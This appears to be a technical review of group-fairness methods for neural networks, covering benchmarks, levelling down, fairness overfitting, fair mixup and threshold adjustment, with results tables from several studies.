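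The accuracy loss that researchers see in practice comes from decisions that go against the model's predicted probabilities. A trade-off curve therefore tends to start flat, because reversing a decision about someone near the threshold barely reduces expected accuracy, and to get steeper as the gap closes.

Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error applies to every classifier built on a representation that hides group membership, and it rises as the representation hides the group better. They also prove that if the best decision rules for the two groups are close, a fair representation leads to similar error rates in both.

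### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses, and definitions of group fairness do not distinguish the two. For example, true positive rates of 63% and 55% could meet at 63%, at 55% or at any other value. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls most group definitions underspecified for this reason. It attributes levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses, to the usual practice of picking the most accurate model that satisfies the definition.

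For demographic parity, Lipton and colleagues proved that using a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to limit the gap in approval rates. Each group's threshold moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. On the Adult dataset, which has about two men for every woman, a threshold of 0.55 for men corresponds to one of about 0.40 for women. Moving both thresholds loses less accuracy than moving one of them further, because changing decisions for people with predicted probabilities near 0.5 reduces accuracy very little. Some men therefore lose a positive decision, even though demographic parity doesn't require it.

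Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers closed gaps by lowering performance in every group, most of all in the group that had been doing best. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* names two exceptions to this levelling down, which occur when model selection fails or when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently. The second exception will rarely apply to a large network.

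Readers cannot detect levelling down from a table that gives only the gaps and a single accuracy for everyone. They can see it in Zhang and colleagues' Adult experiment only because the paper reports the rates for each sex.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

The largest comparison of in-processing methods for neural networks is the benchmark by Han and colleagues, with 45,079 runs. It covers the three gap penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC, an adversary on the model's predictions (AdvDebias), LAFTR and the unconstrained model. The classifiers are networks with two hidden layers for tabular data and ResNets, a standard family of image networks, for photographs. Most datasets have two sensitive attributes, typically sex and race or sex and age.

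The 14 datasets come from only eight sources, because five are prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey, and three use different labels for the same CelebA photographs. Han and colleagues later added online comments from Jigsaw, which they used a language model to convert to lists of numbers.

The benchmark measures fairness in nine ways, including a less common one, the area between the groups' cumulative score curves. This metric compares the share of each group that falls below every possible score and adds up the absolute differences. In Chuang and Mroueh's example of two groups with equal average scores, the soft gap is zero but the area is 0.48. The formula printed in the benchmark omits the absolute value signs, and without them the area would reduce to the soft gap.

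#### Many datasets have little gap to close

Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues trained the unconstrained model ten times on each dataset, with different data splits and random seeds. They recommend against using six of the 14 datasets for fairness research: German, Bank Marketing, KDDCensus (a larger census income dataset) and the ACS tasks on employment, public health coverage and mobility. The gaps between groups on these datasets were either tiny or changed a lot between runs.

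The table gives some of their results for sex, in percentage points. The "constant guess" column shows the accuracy of predicting the more common label for everyone, calculated from the label ratios they report.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Constant guess | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.4% | 75.2% | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 |
| German | 75.4% | 70.0% | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 |
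| KDDCensus | 94.9% | 93.7% | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 15.0 |
| ACS mobility | 76.8% | 76.5% | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ACS employment | 81.6% | 54.3% | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 |
| CelebA, "attractive" | 78.2% | 51.3% | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 70.8 |

On ACS mobility, the model is only 0.3 points more accurate than a constant guess. It gives nearly everyone the same answer, so there is almost no gap between groups. The same happens to a lesser degree on KDDCensus. We can't conclude much from either result about whether the data are fair, because a threshold of 0.5 hides any difference between groups when nearly every score falls on one side of it.

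On ACS employment, by contrast, the model predicts well and gives men and women positive predictions at almost the same rate, yet its equalized odds gap is 10.8 points, nearly all of it from false positives. That leaves plenty to correct for a researcher working on equalized odds. Han and colleagues say that their recommendations are their own and that the right measure depends on the application.

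#### HSIC came first and the adversary was scattered

To combine the datasets, Han and colleagues divided each method's accuracy and fairness by those of the unconstrained model and plotted the results of 27,568 runs together. HSIC had the best trade-off overall. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data, while on images both its fairness and its accuracy were lower relative to the other methods.

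The results for adversarial debiasing were scattered across the plots and formed no trade-off curve. Changing λ did not move them in a consistent direction, although it usually did for the other methods.

Across training runs on tabular and image data, the fairness measures varied more than accuracy did, and LAFTR was the steadiest method. On the Jigsaw comments, accuracy varied more than fairness for most methods. Han and colleagues found it effective to stop training once the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, had decayed to a very low value, so that the stopping point does not depend on a chance drop in the fairness gap.

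They also tried nine image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million weights. Size made no clear difference to accuracy or fairness. With the gap penalty, there was a hint that the more accurate networks had larger gaps, which would be the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but across architectures.

#### What limits the benchmark

The benchmark covers only binary labels and binary groups. For adversarial debiasing, it uses gradient reversal, which Han and colleagues chose for stability, instead of Zhang and colleagues' projection update. The scattered results are therefore evidence against gradient reversal as Han and colleagues tuned it, but not against Zhang and colleagues' method, which the benchmark did not test.

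The descriptions of the training settings are inconsistent. One part of the appendix gives a learning rate of 0.001 that halves every 50 steps, and another gives 0.01 that drops by a factor of 10 every 50 steps. Under the stated stopping rule, training would run for about 350 steps with the first schedule and about 150 with the second. The text describes two layers of 256 units, but the code listing has layers of 512, 256 and 64.

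The fairness weight λ ranged from 0.2 to 4 for the gap penalties and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC. These ranges are less different than they look, because with linear kernels and groups of equal size, HSIC is the squared soft gap divided by 16. The derivative of the weighted HSIC penalty with respect to the gap is therefore λ × gap / 8, compared with λ for the gap penalty.

| Current soft gap | Pull of the gap penalty, λ from 0.2 to 4 | Pull of HSIC, λ from 50 to 1,000 |
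|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 to 4 | 1.25 to 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 to 4 | 0.13 to 2.5 |

HSIC has a stronger effect while the gap is large, and the two ranges mostly overlap near parity. A fair comparison of the methods requires whole trade-off curves, because comparing them at a "medium" λ would be meaningless.

### The same code with other settings

Han and colleagues trained every method on a given dataset with the same settings. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, argue that identical settings can still favour one method. Using the benchmark's public code and tables, they varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture as well as λ and the random seed. They were not promoting a method of their own.

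HSIC lost its clear lead when the training settings changed. On Adult, it had the best trade-off under the original settings, but the prejudice remover and the gap penalty matched or beat it under others. With a large batch and a high learning rate, which a developer might use to train quickly on limited hardware, most methods that had done well failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had been unremarkable, gave good fairness.

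The ranking of the methods also changed between datasets. HSIC was not clearly the best on COMPAS or German, the two smallest tabular datasets, where batches held only 32 people. This is to be expected, because HSIC compares people in pairs and a small batch gives a poor and upwardly biased estimate of dependence. Small batches might also help explain HSIC's weaker results on images, where Han and colleagues used batches of 128, but neither study tested this.

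LAFTR did badly on most tabular datasets but well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's conversion of categories into many 0/1 columns makes it hard to learn a representation, and that LAFTR does better on COMPAS because that dataset has the smallest input. But the benchmark's summary lists 405 input features for COMPAS, against 101 for Adult and 58 for German, so the explanation looks doubtful.

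Among each method's best runs across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. On Adult the leaders were the gap penalty, the prejudice remover and HSIC, and on German all seven methods were close. This comparison suits a developer who can search over many settings. It may overstate the performance of methods whose results vary widely, because they are more likely to produce a lucky run and the best runs were chosen after their scores were known.

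Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a method on other grounds, such as running time and how arbitrary its decisions are. They measure arbitrariness by "ambiguity", the share of people who do not get the same decision from every model in a set of about equally accurate models.

| Method | Training time, KDDCensus | Ambiguity, Adult | Ambiguity, Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6 min 45 s | 0.17 | 0.15 |
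| Gap penalty (demographic parity) | 6 min 50 s | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Prejudice remover | 9 min 50 s | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| HSIC | 10 min 5 s | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| LAFTR | 10 min | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| AdvDebias | 6 min 50 s | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The gap penalty did as well as the best methods on Adult and took almost no extra time. The prejudice remover also needs only the group averages, so its longer time is probably due more to the code than to the method. On Adult, every fairness method raised the share of people whose outcome depends on which of several equally good models the developer happens to keep, and adversarial debiasing nearly tripled it, to almost half.

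### What a comparison has to hold fixed

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) lists four choices besides training settings that can change how the methods rank: the stage at which a method intervenes, how the data record the sensitive attribute, which definition of fairness applies, and whether the test uses scores or yes-or-no decisions. A method has an advantage when it is tested on the definition it was built for. In the *ABCFair* collection, the prejudice remover can pursue only equal positive rates, whereas the penalties from the fairret library can pursue seven definitions.

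ABCFair is a framework that lets developers set each of these choices to suit their case. Four of its ten methods change the data, five change the training and one changes the decisions. It has six datasets, including the five ACS tasks. Two of the methods are fairret penalties that the same researchers designed.

They measure unfairness as the largest relative distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. For the eight loan applicants, the approval rates are 0.75 and 0.25 against 0.5 overall, so the violation is 0.5 on decisions. On scores, it is 0.2. When approvals are rare, the relative violation can be large even though the difference between the groups' rates is small. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of an equally large one, the difference is one percentage point, but the relative violation is 0.33.

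The sixth dataset avoids the problem that biased labels can make a fairer model look less accurate. It has two labels for each of 856 school students, one for how well people predicted the student would do and one for how the student actually did. Defrance and colleagues train on the predictions, which they assume to be far more biased, and test against the actual results. Such datasets are rare and small, so they also run the large census tasks.

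### Adult under two definitions

Liu and colleagues published results in December 2025, from a test of their own Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, that clearly show the choice of fairness definition matters. They trained networks on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute and demographic parity as the goal. The figures are averages over ten runs, with gaps in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
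|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85.63% | 16.52 | 8.43 |
| Gap penalty | 82.42% | 1.29 | 20.15 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.81% | 0.71 | 12.45 |
| HSIC | 82.89% | 2.66 | 18.47 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.04% | 2.13 | 2.35 |
| Adversary | 81.58% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

The gap penalty nearly removed the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. It does not constrain the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, and unequal base rates make it easy for that difference to grow. Because 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, a model that approves 18% of each sex can accept at most 58% of the high-earning men but could accept every high-earning woman.

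The gap penalty and the prejudice remover both depend only on the groups' average scores, as an earlier section showed, yet their equal opportunity gaps differ by nearly eight points. The difference must come from the weights, the shape of the penalty and the training, so these can change the gap by that much even when two methods match the same quantity.

Adversarial debiasing left the average demographic parity gap about the same as the unconstrained model's, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and lowered accuracy by four points. This agrees with the scattered results of Han and colleagues but not with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary reduced both equalized odds gaps on the same dataset to about a point or less, after careful tuning and with a different update.

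Cauchy-Schwarz clearly does best on these figures because it is the only method with both gaps below three points. A model can keep both gaps small, but it will then have a gap in false positive rates, which the table omits. If a model approves 18% of each sex and half the high earners of each, it must wrongly approve about 4% of the lower-earning men and 14% of the lower-earning women.

Other numbers in the same paper make the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's win harder to trust. In a separate table for Adult, the lower approval rate under the penalty is 97.75% of the higher one. The main results give a gap of 2.42 points, but the two figures are consistent only if the higher rate is about 108%, which is impossible. The kernel width is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues write in one place that they set it with the median heuristic and in another that they used a width of 10. When they compared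 widths, the model with a width of 10 had a demographic parity gap of 20.27, larger than that of the unconstrained model.

As described earlier, HSIC gives a weak signal when one group is small, and the results for race on Adult fit this. The smaller racial group is about a tenth of the data, and HSIC cut the gap only from 13.47 to 7.90, while the gap penalty cut it to 2.45. HSIC lost no accuracy, so it may just have needed a weight above 1,000, the largest value searched.

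### Photographs and faulty labels

Enforcing parity reduces accuracy much more on CelebA than on Adult. When Liu and colleagues trained image networks to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", the unconstrained network was 78% accurate, and its positive prediction rates for men and women differed by 52 percentage points. All five penalties they tried reduced the gap to four points or less, but accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%. A constant guess is right 51% of the time, so the networks lost about half of their improvement over that baseline. The initial gap was three times as large as on Adult. A fair predictor of this label may have no practical use, but CelebA is a standard test dataset.

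Fairness is harder to achieve when the labels are worse for one group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests this on segmentation, where a network marks which pixels belong to an object. On face images, Parikh, Frank and their co-authors shrank the training outlines for half of the women and left the men's unchanged. They then scored the networks by the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, as a percentage of the area the two cover together.

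| Training | Faces: average overlap | Faces: gap | Skin images: average overlap | Skin images: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.1 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 19.6 |
| Gap penalty (demographic parity) | 93.0 | 5.6 | 79.6 | 13.6 |
| Gap penalty (equalized odds) | 93.0 | 5.7 | 79.8 | 13.9 |
| Adversary | 92.4 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 13.9 |
| MMD penalty | 92.8 | 6.3 | 80.0 | 13.0 |

On faces, no fairness method in the table improved on the unconstrained network, and the adversary and the MMD penalty widened the gap. The equalized odds penalty compares the network's output with the faulty outlines, so it does not separate fair predictions from ones that repeat the fault. The other methods push the groups' outputs or features together, which does not correct the outlines.

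On the skin images, every method narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin but lowered the average overlap, which looks like levelling down. With the demographic parity penalty, the average fell by 2.1 points and the gap by 6.0. The lighter group's overlap must therefore have fallen by at least 2.1 points, whatever the mix of skin tones in the test set. If the two groups count equally, it fell by about five points and the darker group's rose by about one.

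The researchers' own method did much better, with an average of 96.8 and a gap of 0.5 on faces. It learns a separate labelling style for each group, then predicts everyone's label in the style of the group with cleaner labels. This requires one group to have cleaner labels and somebody to identify that group correctly.

### An adversary inside a pretrained model

The most favourable recent evidence for adversarial training comes from tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on a huge number of tables that then make predictions for a new table from labelled example rows, without changing their weights. A bank using such a model never trains it, so there is no training loss for the bank to add a fairness term to. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the fairness term during pretraining.

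One method trains a network on artificial tables, with a random column in each treated as the sensitive attribute. The network learns to predict the label while a second output, attached through gradient reversal, is trained to predict that column. After training, a user such as a bank marks the real sensitive attribute in its example rows, and the model gives less weight to that attribute and its proxies. The bank doesn't need to know the group of the person it is scoring.

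Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from the ACS data, covering five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, it improved the fairness measures by 32% to 75% and reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. Increasing λ steadily reduced both the fairness gaps and the accuracy, a pattern that Han and colleagues could not get from their adversary. Pretraining on so many varied tables may make it more stable to train the two opposing outputs together, but the two studies' networks and data differ too much to tell.

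An adversary's failure during training proves little about whether the representations still encode the sensitive attribute, so new classifiers were also trained on the finished representations. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. For the sensitive attribute, the AUC was 0.746 with a comparable model that had no fairness term and 0.542 with the largest fairness weight λ.

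These averages need some care because many of the 120 tasks may have had little to correct. Han and colleagues found almost no demographic parity gap for sex or race in three of the five ACS problems, and a large percentage improvement on a tiny gap matters little.

Kenfack and colleagues also compared their model with classical models trained for a single task under a fairness constraint. These were trained with exponentiated gradient, which turns the constraint into a series of reweighted training problems. On income prediction in Alabama, with sex as the protected attribute, their model did as well as the constrained classical models or better on equal opportunity and equalized odds. With age as the protected attribute, the classical models had better trade-offs on both measures.

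On 12 tasks from other datasets, the constraint cut the AUC of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, from 0.803 to about 0.70, while the foundation model with λ = 0.7 stayed at 0.803. Part of that drop may come from using yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, because such decisions rank people poorly even when they are accurate. Defrance and colleagues classify exponentiated gradient as a method that works on yes-or-no decisions.

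## Why can a model that was fair in training be unfair on new data?

A large network can memorise its training data, which hides unfairness. Suppose the bank trains a network on the eight loan applicants until it gives a score of 0.99 to everyone who repaid and 0.01 to everyone who defaulted. The true positive rate is then 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups, so the equalized odds gap and the penalty are both zero, and raising λ changes nothing. But F's score rose from 0.4 to 0.99 only because the network memorised F's record. The next applicant from group 1 with a similar record may still score 0.4 and be refused.

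A demographic parity penalty does not vanish when a network reproduces the training labels, because the network's gap then equals the difference in base rates between the groups. However, a flexible model can close the measured gap by adjusting the scores of a few people in the training data, which does not reduce the gap among new people. Lohaus and colleagues found this problem in kernel classifiers.

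### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested fairness penalties on networks large enough to memorise their training data. In one experiment, they trained a 121-layer network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images. They used 80% of the images for training and 20% for validation, then tested the network on a separate set of 234 images labelled by radiologists. They aimed for equal AUC for men and women, meaning that the network should rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups. The table gives the AUC gap, averaged over the five conditions.

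| Training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on the difference in average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on the ratio of average scores | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The unconstrained network overfitted badly, with an AUC of about 0.95 on its training images and 0.75 on the validation images. Its fairness gap on the training images was almost zero, so the penalties had little to correct.

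Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data than no penalty at all. The evidence is weak because it comes from 234 test images, about 129 of men and 105 of women. On the roughly 44,700 validation images, the penalties hardly moved the gap in either direction, so the safer reading is that they did very little. Even without a penalty, the gap for one condition, consolidation, was 0.006 on the validation images and 0.088 on the test images, so much of the test gap may be due to chance or a difference in labelling.

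Their face recognition experiment gives clearer evidence. The unconstrained network recognised men more accurately than women, so they changed the loss to require a wider separation between the women's faces. The accuracy gap then fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of 1,000 people outside it. Accuracy for women in that second group fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

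A flexible network can also meet one fairness goal while making another worse. Penalizing the difference in average loss reduced the test gap between the sexes, most strongly for consolidation, but for that condition it widened the differences between age groups.

Mao and colleagues wrote partly in reply. Their remedy, described earlier, is to retrain only the last layer, which has far fewer weights to memorise with. This works only if the ordinary network has already learned useful features, so they tested whether it had. Their network for predicting blond hair on CelebA was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 26.8% of the time in the worst combination of sex and hair colour. They cut the hair out of 29,300 photographs, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. On the remaining images, accuracy in the worst combination was 86.3%. The network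 could therefore recognise hair, though the photographs came from its own training set, which probably raised the figure. On the ordinary test set, retraining the last layer also left a smaller difference between training and test fairness than training the whole network with a fairness penalty did.

Fairness can also overfit on tabular data and in smaller networks. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained an unconstrained model and three kinds of penalised model on COMPAS samples of different sizes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. All four had larger gaps on new data than in training, especially when the samples were small. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the training and new-data gaps, while others made it up to twice as large as the unconstrained model's.

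They also prove an upper bound on how much larger the demographic parity gap will be on new data, on average. It grows with the amount of information that the trained weights carry about the features and groups of the people in the training set. It is also proportional to

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 1,000 people this is 0.0040 if the groups are equal and 0.0109 if the split is nine to one, so the bound is 2.7 times looser in the second case, other things being equal.

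### Sampling error in the smallest cell

Part of the problem would remain even if the network memorised nothing. Suppose a model is perfectly fair, with a true positive rate of 70% in both groups. In a sample containing n₀ people with Y = 1 from one group and n₁ from the other, the measured gap has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n₀ + 0.7 × 0.3 / n₁)

| People with Y = 1 in group 0 | People with Y = 1 in group 1 | Standard error | 95% of measured gaps lie within |
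|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.118 | ±0.23 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.084 | ±0.16 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.012 | ±0.02 |

The precision of the estimated gap depends mostly on the smaller cell. If both cells hold 30 people, adding 2,970 to one of them lowers the standard error by less than a third. Small cells are easy to overlook in a large dataset. If group 1 is 10% of 6,000 people and 5% of its members have a positive label, the cell for group 1's positives holds 30 people.

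With 30 people per cell, this fair model would show a gap of at least 10 points nearly half the time. A developer who then adds a penalty trains the network to remove a gap that exists only in the sample. The network can do this by changing its decisions for three of the 30 people in one cell, which may create a real gap among future applicants.

Larger or stratified batches make the penalty less noisy from one training step to the next, but they help less with fairness on new data. They draw the same 30 people again and again, so the sampling error in the data remains.

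### Fair mixup

One remedy is to penalise the network at points between the people in the training data as well as at the people themselves. This is the idea of fair mixup, the method that Chuang and Mroueh proposed as an improvement on gap regularization. It starts by blending a person x₀ from group 0 with a person x₁ from group 1:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the person from group 0, and at t = 1 it is the person from group 1. Let μ(t) be the average score of the blends over all such pairs. As t goes from 0 to 1, μ(t) moves from the average score in group 0 to the average score in group 1. The soft gap is the net change along this path:

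soft gap = |μ(1) − μ(0)| = |∫₀¹ μ′(t) dt|

Fair mixup takes the absolute value inside the integral instead:

R = ∫₀¹ |μ′(t)| dt

In the soft gap, a rise in the model's average output on one part of the path cancels a fall on another. R adds the sizes of the rises and falls, so it can never be smaller than the soft gap. If the average output is 0.6 for both groups but 0.8 for the halfway blends, the soft gap is 0, while R is 0.4, from a rise of 0.2 and a fall of 0.2. Driving R to zero therefore forces the soft gap to zero, but a soft gap of zero doesn't guarantee that R is zero.

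By the chain rule, μ′(t) is the average of ∇f(x_t) · (x₁ − x₀), where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. To save computation, training uses one random t per batch. For equalized odds, the method blends data only from people with the same label, then adds the results for the two labels.

If the score is a linear function of the features, the path between the groups is a straight line and R equals the soft gap. R can differ from the soft gap only when the path bends. Penalising R should therefore help prevent overfitting, since a network that adjusts the scores of a few memorised people tends to bend the path.

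A blend of two face photographs looks like a double exposure, so for photographs Chuang and Mroueh blend the values in one of the network's hidden layers instead of the inputs.

The extra constraint can make a model nearly discard a useful feature even when the groups have the same average on it. Chuang and Mroueh solve a simplified case with fixed features exactly. Suppose two features predict repayment equally well. Along the path between the groups, the average of the first rises steadily by 1, while the average of the second rises by 1 and then returns to its starting value. With λ₁ = 9 and λ₂ = 1, gap regularization again gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1, while the squared version of fair mixup gives them weights of 0.10 and 0.03.

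#### Results

Chuang and Mroueh compared fair mixup with gap regularization, adversarial debiasing and an unconstrained model. They plotted test-set fairness against average precision, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

- On Adult, with a small network and ten runs per setting, fair mixup had the best trade-off for demographic parity. For equalized odds it was only slightly better than gap regularization, though its average precision was sometimes higher than the unconstrained model's.
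- On CelebA, they predicted whether a face was labelled attractive, smiling or wavy-haired. Fair mixup beat the other methods by a wide margin on demographic parity, and blending in the hidden layer usually improved it further.
- For toxicity, they used 22,835 online comments that mentioned Black or Asian people. Annotators had labelled 18.8% of the first kind and 6.4% of the second as toxic. Fair mixup again had the best trade-off for both definitions.

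Gap regularization minimises the training gap directly. It did better than fair mixup on Adult's training set but lost that advantage on the test set.

In Halevy and colleagues' census tests, which covered 80 prediction tasks from ten US states over four years, fair mixup did worse than ordinary training on both fairness and accuracy in nearly every experiment. It performed acceptably only when it optimised for one group at a time, as Chuang and Mroueh had designed it to. Plain mixup, which blends random pairs of people along with their labels and has no fairness term, did better than both fair mixup and ordinary training. The benefit of fair mixup may therefore come mostly from training on blends.

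### Choosing the fairness weight on held-out data

Another remedy keeps the penalty but sets its strength using data the network was not fitted to. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, split the data in half. Gradient descent fits the network to one half, using the current fairness weights. After each step, the method measures the true gaps on the other half and raises the weight of any constraint the network violates there.

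The network may have millions of weights that can memorise the first half of the data, but only a handful of fairness weights depend on the second half. Cotter and colleagues prove, for two versions of the method, that the difference between the fairness violation on the held-out half and on new data does not depend on how complex the network is. The proofs assume either a near-perfect optimiser or strongly convex losses. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, so the evidence that the method works for them has to come from experiments.

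The table gives averages over 100 random splits for networks deliberately made larger than necessary. On Adult, each group's rate of positive decisions had to be at least 80% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, no group's true positive rate could exceed the overall one by more than 5%. The violation is how far the worst group misses its limit, so a negative value means every group met its limit by some margin.

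| Dataset | Where the constraint was enforced | Violation there | Violation on test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nowhere | 0.077 (training data) | 0.075 | 15.6% |
| Adult | All the training data | 0 | 0.011 | 15.6% |
| Adult | Held-out half | 0 | 0.005 | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | Nowhere | 0.004 (training data) | 0.046 | 35.3% |
| COMPAS | All the training data | −0.005 | 0.038 | 35.3% |
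| COMPAS | Held-out half | −0.003 | 0.004 | 37.8% |

The effect of memorisation is clear on COMPAS. The unconstrained network nearly met the constraint on its training data, but its violation was ten times as large on the test data, so enforcing the constraint on the training data had almost no effect. Enforcing it on held-out data nearly removed the violation but raised the error by 2.5 points, because the network learned from only half the records. On a Google dataset of business listings, splitting the data this way made no difference to the violation.

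Cherepanova and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to held-out validation images, but the average test gap was between 0.054 and 0.091, compared with 0.047 without a penalty. The penalty could still change the network's own weights, so the network could overfit the validation images too. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it should have shrunk the gap on the validation images, and that gap grew slightly. The researchers infer that the penalties are poor substitutes for the AUC gap they were meant to close.

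### Chance differences between training runs

Two networks can differ in fairness even if they have the same data, settings and accuracy. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small network 50 times to predict income from US census data. They measured the average of the true positive and false positive gaps between men and women. This average gap varied widely between runs, while the F₁ score, a measure of accuracy, stayed fairly stable. The variation persisted when they trained with methods for reducing bias.

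Training has two standard sources of randomness, the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. When runs used the same order but different starting weights, their fairness rose and fell together from one pass through the data (an epoch) to the next, with a correlation of 0.94. When they used the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The order of the most recent examples matters most. Continuing the training of 1,000 different saved networks on one shared sequence of batches brought them all to about the same fairness gap within an epoch.

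High-earning women, the rarest combination of sex and income in the data, are again the weak point. The share of them whose predicted class changed at some point late in training was almost twice that of any other combination.

Stopping before the network memorises its training data is sensible because it leaves the penalty with errors to act on. But the gap swings from one epoch to the next long after accuracy has settled, which makes early stopping less useful. A developer who keeps the epoch with the smallest validation gap is partly choosing a lucky one, and needs a separate test set to measure the actual gap. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by tying the stopping point to the learning rate.

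Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness gaps in the last 200 epochs of a single run were distributed almost exactly like the final gaps of 200 separate runs. A developer can therefore estimate the variation between runs by training once. The estimate leaves out variation from splitting the data differently, because the study used the same split for every run.

They also deliberately ordered the data in one final epoch so that its last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This made an unconstrained network about as fair as reweighting the data or adding an equalized odds penalty did. An order with three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap, even in networks trained with those methods. Someone who controls the order of the data could therefore weaken a fairness penalty without altering any records.

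### When the population changes

All the remedies so far assume that new applicants resemble those in the training data. Suppose the bank approves 40% of each group. In group 0, half the applicants repay, the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 10%. In group 1, 30% repay and the rates are 75% and 25%. Then a large employer of group 0 closes, and only 30% of that group's applicants can now repay. If the model's true and false positive rates stay the same, it approves 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28% of group 0. The demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 12 points, although the model hasn't changed, while the equal opportunity gap is still 5 points.

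The mix of groups can also change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, point out that if π is the share of group 1 in the population, and r₀ and r₁ are the approval rates of the two groups, the overall approval rate is

r₀ + π (r₁ − r₀)

The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap. In the original batch of eight, the approval rate is 0.25 for group 1 and 0.75 for the other group, so the bank approves 50% of applicants when the groups are the same size and 35% when group 1 grows to 80%. The gap stays at 0.5 because neither group's approval rate has changed.

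If the gap between groups' approval rates is small, a model's overall approval rate cannot change much when only the mix of groups changes. But an ordinary fairness constraint does not fix the overall rate itself, so the model may approve far more or far fewer people than the bank intended. Taturyan and colleagues constrain both the gap and the overall rate. They train 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and combine them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target across a range of mixes.

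The method was trained on census records from California and tested on 11 other states. It stayed closer to the target approval rate than the methods with ordinary fairness constraints, whose approval rates fell below the target in states with a high proportion of White residents. Its accuracy was similar or higher overall, but on the Adult dataset it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the demographic parity gap was small.

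Even its approval rate varied slightly across the states. The guarantee covers changes in the mix of groups, but it assumes that the make-up of each group stays the same. But members of the same racial group differ between California and other states in their incomes, jobs and education.

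## Does fairness training beat adjusting the thresholds afterwards?

Both the theory and the largest direct test favour adjusting thresholds over fairness training when the data are tabular and the decision maker knows each person's group. The evidence on images and text is thinner, and a decision maker who doesn't know the group needs another method. Researchers nonetheless often assume that fairness training works better. Ferrara, for example, writes that in-processing methods "typically achieve the most optimal mathematical trade-off" because they optimise accuracy and fairness together.

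### Two thresholds and a coin

Hardt and colleagues set each group's threshold by choosing a point on its ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

Suppose a bank has two equally sized groups of borrowers, half of each group repays, and the model predicts repayment better for group 0. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the true positive rate.

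| Rule | Group 0 | Group 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 20%, 80% | 15%, 60% | 76.25% |
| Equal opportunity: 0.5 for group 0, 0.35 for group 1 | 20%, 80% | 40%, 80% | 75% |
| Equalized odds | 15%, 60% | 15%, 60% | 72.5% |

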